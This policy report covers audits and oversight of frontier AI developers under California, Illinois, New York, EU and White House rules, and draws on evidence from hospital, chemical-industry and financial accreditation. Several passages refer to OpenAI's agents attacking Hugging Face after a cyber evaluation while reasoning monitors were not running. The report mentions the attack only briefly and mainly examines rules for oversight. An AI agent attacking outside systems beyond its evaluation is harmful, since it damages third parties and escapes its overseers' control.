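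The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. Its four outside advisers were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, three of whom had worked on technology for the federal government. The report addresses most of the weaknesses in the laws Newsom had signed two months earlier. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

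Under California's proposal, verifiers would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical competence. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would turn the state's standards into test procedures, carry out continuing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings. By contrast, no regulator had a right to the details that OpenAI removed from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

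The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that developers would no longer hire their own. Johnson quotes METR's Rif Saurous, who told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. Assigning auditors would remove much of the reason for that pressure if developers also had to give them full access.

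One proposal, however, would slightly discourage thorough audits. It would add a surcharge to the fees that developers pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. If audits are compulsory, developers cannot avoid the surcharge altogether, but they could reduce it by choosing a cheaper, shallower audit. A flat charge on each large developer would raise the same money without rewarding shallower audits.

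Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline would matter most if the law also defined critical incidents more broadly. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation on 27 June. If the law had covered that kind of warning and set a 48-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state by 29 June, 12 days before the agents began to attack Hugging Face. The shorter deadline might have changed little for the attack itself, because OpenAI announced its responsibility soon after working out what had happened.

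The strongest proposed power is an emergency shutdown. State officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order when the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what went wrong.

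A finding that a safety committee received its papers two days late would fall far short of that threshold, and it should not trigger a shutdown. To make developers fix a weak committee, the state would also need milder sanctions, such as a pause on new releases.

The recommendations are not binding. Legislators could propose new bills from 7 December, when they returned to Sacramento, and Newsom had suggested a special session on the subject. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether most of the recommendations become law. Johnson reports that Becerra supported funding CalCompute during his campaign, but that does not mean he supports the whole package.

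### Illinois and New York

*Trust but Verify* reports that Singer and colleagues credit California's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, which SB 53 does not.

An annual audit is better suited to reviewing a committee than a model. Customers may have moved on to a model's replacement by the time an auditor reports on it, but an auditor of the committee can review a whole year of release decisions. If the developer chooses which decisions to trace, though, each year's report to Illinois could cover only a release that went well.

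An audit for Illinois might also count in California. SB 813 directs the state agency to avoid duplicate work by accepting reports that companies prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. The developer would still have to show where the two sets of requirements differ. If California adopted demanding criteria in 2027, auditors could include them in the Illinois audit from the start so that one audit would serve both states.

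New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act relies on published frameworks and incident reports and does not require an audit. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations, which is less than Anthropic takes in as revenue in half an hour.

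The law also creates an AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department already examines companies on site and orders them to fix the problems it finds. The new office starts with narrower powers over AI developers, but its staff will at least work alongside people who know how companies behave when they want to hide something from an examiner.

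### What the European Commission can demand

The EU has the strongest public powers of any regime in the table. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a developer for documents, and if these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The experts can access the model through the developer's ordinary interface or, where necessary, access its source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw the model from the EU market.

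An outside evaluator working for the Commission would therefore report to a public authority that can act on its findings, which METR does not do at Anthropic. The developer also would not be the evaluator's client. But the Commission must first decide to open an evaluation, and it is not required to do so every year.

Developers arrange the routine outside checks themselves. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, the Act's term for severe, large-scale dangers. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, and when the developer searches early for qualified evaluators but cannot find any. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

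The exception for developers that search for a suitable evaluator and fail to find one is sensible while evaluators are scarce. Without it, a model could be blocked because an evaluator such as METR was too busy. But the exception also gives developers little reason to help the profession grow, and a developer could qualify for it by offering such poor access or impossible deadlines that no suitable evaluator applied.

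Reports from outside evaluators go to the Commission's AI Office with the developer's own account of the model, while the public may get only a summary. The evaluations cover the model, not the committee that approves it. But signatories promise adequate resources for the people who oversee risk, and the Commission can request documents, probably including a committee's minutes, to check whether a developer is complying.

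Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Signatories can use the Code to show compliance, which gives it some of the effect of deemed status in American hospitals.

The Act gives standards bodies a more direct opening through harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes one, a developer that meets it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. If such a standard included a test of whether an oversight body can delay a release, developers would have a commercial reason to pass it. The standard's writers would have to persuade the Commission that the test belonged there.

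### The White House Accord

The US government has chosen a pledge, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

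Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes from the document:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work as intended.
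4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from everyone else and sees that the company fixes what they find.

As written, the Accord requires a better audit than most developers had. The outside auditor must check whether the company's monitoring actually operates. OpenAI's tools for checking its models' reasoning were not running during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, and an auditor following the Accord should have asked why.

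The auditor examines the controls and reports to the committee, but nobody examines the committee, and the Accord provides no further step if the committee does nothing about an alarming report. The Accord also doesn't define "independent", unlike the stock exchange rule for audit committees. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

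OpenAI and Anthropic already had committees roughly like the one described in the pledge. Meta and xAI would have to change more to meet it, because their 2025 frameworks left such decisions to their own staff. A committee of outside directors would make a difference there if its members had the time and information to disagree with Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk.

The companies have since pledged to set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to a White House announcement reported in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news article from early December. The committees will also judge whether their own companies are keeping to the Accord.

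Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal penalty. A company that publicly and falsely claimed to have had an independent audit might still face a claim for misleading customers, like the one California has brought against OpenAI. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton in charge, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used to chair the SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, so he knows how the government oversees auditors. The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the beginning of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

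The document says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. If Congress did so, the four layers would be a reasonable first draft, but Congress would have to add a definition of independence, a regulator to receive the auditor's report, and some consequence for a committee that ignored the report.

### Fifty states, fifty audits

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, has long argued for a single national standard in place of differing state rules. A developer that operates nationwide might have to satisfy auditors in several states, each with its own definition of an incident and its own deadline. In 2025, some Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation for similar reasons.

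The cost of audits would be a much heavier burden for smaller developers. If all 50 states required a separate audit at the lowest level of assurance, at $600,000 each, the total would be $30 million. That is about four hours of Anthropic's revenue, but 6% of annual revenue for a developer that had only just reached SB 53's threshold of $500 million a year. The smaller developer would have good reason to complain about such a serious burden.

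Duplicate audits would waste auditors' time even faster than money. If each of the 50 states required its own annual audit, five frontier developers would need 250 audits a year. The few specialist evaluators would spend their time repeating the same interviews for different states and have little left to examine any one committee thoroughly.

But fragmentation is a reason for states to accept one another's audits, and they have started to. California has told its agency to reuse similar work, while New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, the experts whose 2025 report led to SB 53 also argued that a well-chosen state law could reduce the burden of fragmentation by giving other states something to copy. Fragmentation would be a much stronger objection to state rules if Congress had a national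 audit requirement ready to replace them.

### The federal case for self-regulation

The Trump administration objects to compulsory oversight at any level, arguing that heavy regulation would slow American companies and help China overtake them. When the White House unveiled the Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An executive order in June had set up voluntary federal testing of advanced models. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

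There is a reasonable case for letting companies act before lawmakers do, because a company can change a procedure in a week, while a legislature may take two years to correct a bad rule. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it did not prevent the attack. If lawmakers write detailed tests for today's models, they could easily require auditors in 2029 to check for dangers that no longer matter.

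But OpenAI's own committees and written framework did not prevent the attack either. SB 53's failure is also weak evidence against audits, because the law doesn't require them. A rule that the committee must see test results before anyone sets a release date would delay a developer by days at most, and it wouldn't go out of date when the models changed.

The June order limits what federal agencies may do under it and does not change state law. In December 2025, Trump tried to discourage state rules by telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a judge could strike one down or Congress could override one. Developers therefore have some reason to delay spending on compliance with California's next requirements.

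### Who writes the rules that developers endorse

People who want stricter regulation worry that large developers, which now say they welcome oversight, may be helping to write rules they already meet. They also worry that a weak audit law could protect these developers, because a certified company could tell courts and customers that an independent expert had checked everything.

Lennett reports that the White House called off the signing of an earlier draft of the June order after pressure from Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks. The order Trump eventually signed was nearly identical, so the lobbying seems to have achieved little beyond a short delay. In September, Musk and Zuckerberg signed the Accord, which lets the companies write their own standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and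 police yourselves".

The same few people who advise governments also have ties to developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the 2025 expert report behind SB 53, contributed to *Trust but Verify*, and later joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group for *Trust but Verify*, is now at OpenAI. Hadfield, one of California's four advisers, proposed a market of licensed private regulators in 2019 with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Disclosure and waiting periods therefore matter for advisers as well as auditors. These ties don't show that anyone gave bad advice, and a state that refused to listen to people with industry experience would write worse rules.

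A developer's support for a rule is also poor evidence that the rule is weak. A careful company may want the law to bind its careless competitors, since it loses customers whenever it delays a model and they do not. The changes to SB 813 in the legislature were mixed for developers, who lost the legal presumption that would have been the bill's most valuable benefit to them but avoided a state commission.

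A more useful test is whether a rule would take away control that developers have so far insisted on keeping. The Accord mostly would not, because the company still chooses its auditor and its own directors receive the findings. Under California's recommendations, the state would assign the auditors and receive everything they wrote, so OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer choose their evaluators or keep findings from regulators.

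## Measuring whether accreditation changed conduct

If a developer reports fewer incidents in the year after its safety committee earns accreditation, the accreditation may not be the cause, though the accreditor will probably claim credit. The developer may have been improving already, its competitors may have improved just as much, or its staff may have stopped recording incidents. Researchers have spent decades trying to separate such explanations in studies of hospitals, chemical plants and listed companies.

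### Why certified organisations look better

Suppose 50 careful bakeries get two complaints a year each, and 50 careless ones get six. When a hygiene certificate becomes available, only the careful bakeries apply, because they can pass without changing anything. A year later, the certified bakeries get a third as many complaints as the others, although the certificate hasn't prevented any. This is a selection effect, and it can also hide a real benefit. If the careless bakeries apply instead, hoping to repair their reputations, a certificate that helps them may look useless.

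Certifiers also tend to measure what is easy to count. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared accredited and unaccredited American hospitals on 16 measures of whether staff had followed recommended procedures. Some of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. Accredited hospitals scored slightly better, but a hospital can improve on the procedures its accreditor checks without saving more patients.

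A fair comparison needs four things:

- measurements from before accreditation began
- a similar group without accreditation, measured over the same period
- an outcome that neither the accreditor nor the organisation can easily adjust
- a reason why some organisations got accredited that has nothing to do with how well they would have done anyway

Comparing accredited developers with others, before and after accreditation, lets researchers subtract changes that would have happened regardless. If accredited developers go from ten incidents a year to six while the others go from ten to seven, accreditation has prevented one incident a year instead of four. The best way to keep organisations' own choices from distorting the comparison is to assign them at random, as researchers did with factories in Gujarat. Otherwise, researchers can look for a legal threshold or a date that the organisations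 did not choose.

### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

Deemed status lets American hospitals choose between private accreditation and state inspection, so researchers can compare the two. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) examined 4.2 million Medicare admissions to 3,337 accredited hospitals and 1,063 state-inspected ones, adjusting for patients' age and illnesses and for hospitals' size and location.

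| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation had no meaningful association with mortality. The gap of four deaths per 1,000 medical patients would matter if it were real, but it missed the strict statistical threshold they had set because they were making several comparisons. They did not find a clear benefit, but this does not prove that there was none.

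Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that the accredited and state-inspected hospitals were too different to compare. About 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited ones, and statistical adjustment may not remove such a large difference. Lam and colleagues expected any remaining bias to favour accreditation, because wealthier hospitals would be more likely to seek it.

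Pellegrini also counted 170 published articles with statistical results, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of the international research, reports a similar pattern among 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes, with 15 finding benefits and five finding none. But if many of these studies compare hospitals that volunteered for accreditation with hospitals that did not, they share the same flaw, and a large number of favourable results does not correct it.

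Studies with different designs can reach opposite conclusions about accreditation. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* compares the same South Korean hospitals before and after accreditation, and finds that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell. Better treatment across the country could have produced the same fall. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* allows for wider trends, and finds no significant overall improvement and a possible rise in hospital deaths. The two countries' programmes also differ, so study design may not explain the whole disagreement.

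The comparison by Lam and colleagues cannot show what would happen without any inspection, because state inspectors visited the unaccredited hospitals. The Joint Commission's unannounced visits provide better evidence on that. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* compares patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The hospitals did not choose the week, so selection is much less of a problem. According to Lam and colleagues' summary, mortality fell for patients admitted that week and then returned to its previous level. Staff apparently changed what they did, but only while inspectors were in the building. An AI developer might similarly send its committee complete papers only in the month of the audit, which is a good reason to sample decisions from the whole year.

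### Responsible Care before and after certification

In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. As public trust in chemical companies fell, the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that it made a condition of membership in 1989. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress. A decade later, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

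*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (King and Lenox, 2000) used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the program, a less familiar selection effect than cleaner companies joining.

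Members also improved more slowly than non-members. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they described the evidence that members did worse as weak. They were more confident that the programme had not made members improve faster.

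Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over those years, so a member could have truthfully reported a large reduction that had nothing to do with Responsible Care. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants were 2% higher than in 2017, though more facilities began reporting during that period. The 2025 edition reports a 6% reduction. Neither figure is compared with non-members' emissions, so neither shows whether the programme made a difference.

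In 2002, a representative of the programme answered King and Lenox's research by pointing out that it had since adopted a new management system and outside verification of security (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, members also had to get outside certification of their management systems. That gave researchers a date that individual members had not chosen:

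| Study | Sample, 1996 to 2010 | Effect of outside certification |
|---|---|---|
| Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* | 821 plants | No discernible change in emissions |
| Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* | 1,136 plants | No significant change in the likelihood or severity of accidents |

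A likely reason is that the certifiers checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing goals but did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company could pass with modest goals. An AI standard would have the same weakness if it required a committee to have a process for reviewing releases but did not require that the committee get results in time.

The programme may still have done some good. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents between 1988 and 2001, before certification began. Accidents damage a company's own plant and injure its own workers, so members had more reason to act on advice about preventing accidents than on advice about pollution. If this explains the reduction, AI developers may cooperate more readily on protecting their models from theft than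 on preventing harm to people outside the company.

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up its programme. A certificate can therefore benefit a company even if it does little for the people living near its factory. King later concluded, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on impartial checks on members, together with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

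### When companies keep their promises to police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives some penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones kept their promises to police themselves.

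Factories were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement, especially for struggling organisations.

The result on threats may partly be another selection effect, which would make it weaker evidence against using levers than it seems. A factory that promises to reform only after a regulator threatens it probably did not want to reform. An AI regulator should therefore expect promises made under pressure to need more checking afterwards. It could use developers' past records to decide where to look, so that a developer that had broken its own safety framework twice would get more inspections than one that had kept to it.

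### What the Sarbanes-Oxley control audits achieved

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act closely parallels auditing a safety committee. Since 2004, larger listed companies have had to pay their auditor to test both their accounts and the internal controls meant to prevent errors in them. In an SEC survey published in 2009, these companies reported an average yearly compliance cost of about $2.3 million, down from $2.9 million before regulators relaxed their guidance in 2007. Smaller companies paid less, but more relative to their size.

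The benefits are harder to measure. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found in 2013 that companies exempt from the control audit had to correct their published accounts more often than companies subject to it. But the exempt companies were also smaller and had fewer accountants. A 2014 review of more than 120 papers by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan found signs that financial reporting had improved, but not enough evidence to establish how much the Act had contributed. The control audit's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of the PCAOB and independent audit committees, which the Act also introduced, and of Enron's collapse, which had frightened directors.

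In 2010, Peter Iliev got a better estimate of Section 404's effect by comparing companies just above and just below a size threshold. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands did not have to comply at first. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but their costs rose and, on balance, their market value fell. His result applies to small companies in the rule's expensive early years, and may not hold for a company the size of Anthropic. There are also too few AI developers to repeat the method, since hardly any would be close to a threshold.

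Favourable reports on companies' financial controls have often been wrong. Sarah Rice and David Weber found in 2012 that only a minority of companies whose accounts later proved wrong because of weak controls had reported those weaknesses at the time. An accreditor of safety committees should check after every serious incident whether its last report missed the cause.

### Signs of ceremonial compliance

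Two organisations with the same certificate can differ greatly in how much they follow the standard in practice rather than only on paper. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified companies in China chose how closely to follow the standard, depending partly on how much their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected.

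At an AI developer, five signs would justify a closer look, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How an auditor could tell |
|---|---|---|
| The committee never delays anything | No model has given it a good reason | Look for approvals despite a failed test or a recommended delay |
| Papers arrive after the decision | There was one genuine emergency | Compare the dates for a whole year of decisions |
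| Managers close findings without a test | The fault was only in the wording of a policy | Repeat the test that revealed the fault |
| The audit's scope narrows | The auditor examined the missing areas last year | Check whether the missing areas are where earlier audits found faults |
| The developer changes auditor after a bad report | The contract had reached its agreed end | Read the contract and interview the previous auditor |

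OpenAI's committee does not show the first sign, since its chair testified that it had formally asked for two delays. But a committee could delay an unimportant model once a year to look independent and still show the other signs. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement so that a developer cannot get a weaker contract by changing auditors.

### Three indicators for a safety committee

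Nobody could judge an AI accreditor by counting catastrophes. Suppose each of five developers has a serious accident once every ten years on average. Accreditation that halved the risk would reduce the expected number over four years from two to one, a difference that could easily be luck. An accreditor needs indicators that change sooner, such as these three:

- the median number of days from a finding to a fix that someone outside the responsible team has tested
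- the share of incidents that the committee hears about before anyone outside the company does
- the share of overruled safety advice that appears in the official record

The following figures are invented. They cover a developer's first two years of accreditation, and the auditor collected the first year's figures itself.

| Indicator | Year 1 | Year 2, according to the developer | Year 2, after the auditor's checks |
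|---|---|---|---|
| Median days to a verified fix | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Incidents the committee heard about first | 8 of 20 (40%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Overruled advice on record | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

In the second year, the auditor made nine findings. The developer closed seven after 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 days, which gives a median of 30 days. It left the other two out of the calculation, though they were still open after more than 200 days. When the auditor repeated the tests, the three quickest fixes failed, and working fixes took 120, 150 and 170 days. With these corrected times and all nine findings included, the median is 120 days. The developer has improved, but by much less than it claimed. It could also lower the median by persuading the auditor to record fewer difficult findings, so the accreditor should have a second auditor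 review a sample of the evidence for faults the first one left out.

The developer raised the second indicator by sending the committee 30 trivial reports, such as brief outages of a test server. Without them, the committee heard first about 15 of 20 incidents. The auditor can prevent this by fixing the definition of an incident before the year begins. A developer can also keep serious incidents out of the log. To detect this, the auditor can randomly sample monitoring alerts and customer complaints and check whether each one reached the log and the committee. An incident that the committee never heard about should count as a failure even if no outsider discovered it.

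Overruled advice is the hardest of the three to count, because nobody has a list of the cases missing from the record. The developer recorded 12 cases and claimed that there were no others. The auditor searched emails and interviewed staff before looking at the record, and found ten cases, six of which the developer had recorded. If those ten are typical, the record covers 60% of cases, and the true total is about 20. Managers could defeat this check by asking staff to give unwelcome advice only by phone, or to stop giving it. The auditor should therefore ask staff in private whether they have held anything back, and look for alarming test results that prompted no written recommendation.

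The improvement from three cases in ten to six in ten could also be chance, because the samples are small. The auditor could search for more cases or combine several years of data, and should publish the raw counts alongside the percentages.

Even accurate figures would not show that accreditation caused the change. Suppose a similar developer without accreditation cut its median time to a verified fix from 150 days to 130 over the same period. The accredited developer improved by 30 days and the other by 20, so accreditation might explain the ten-day difference. With only one company on each side, that difference could also have another cause.

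An accreditor could get better evidence by collecting the indicators from every participating developer for a year before it accredits anyone, then drawing lots to decide which developers go first. With only five developers, the comparison would still be rough. The accreditor could enlarge the sample by randomly choosing which teams within each developer to audit first, though improvements might spread to the other teams and make the audits look less effective than they were. Someone other than the accreditor should analyse the results. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality and to make the findings public.
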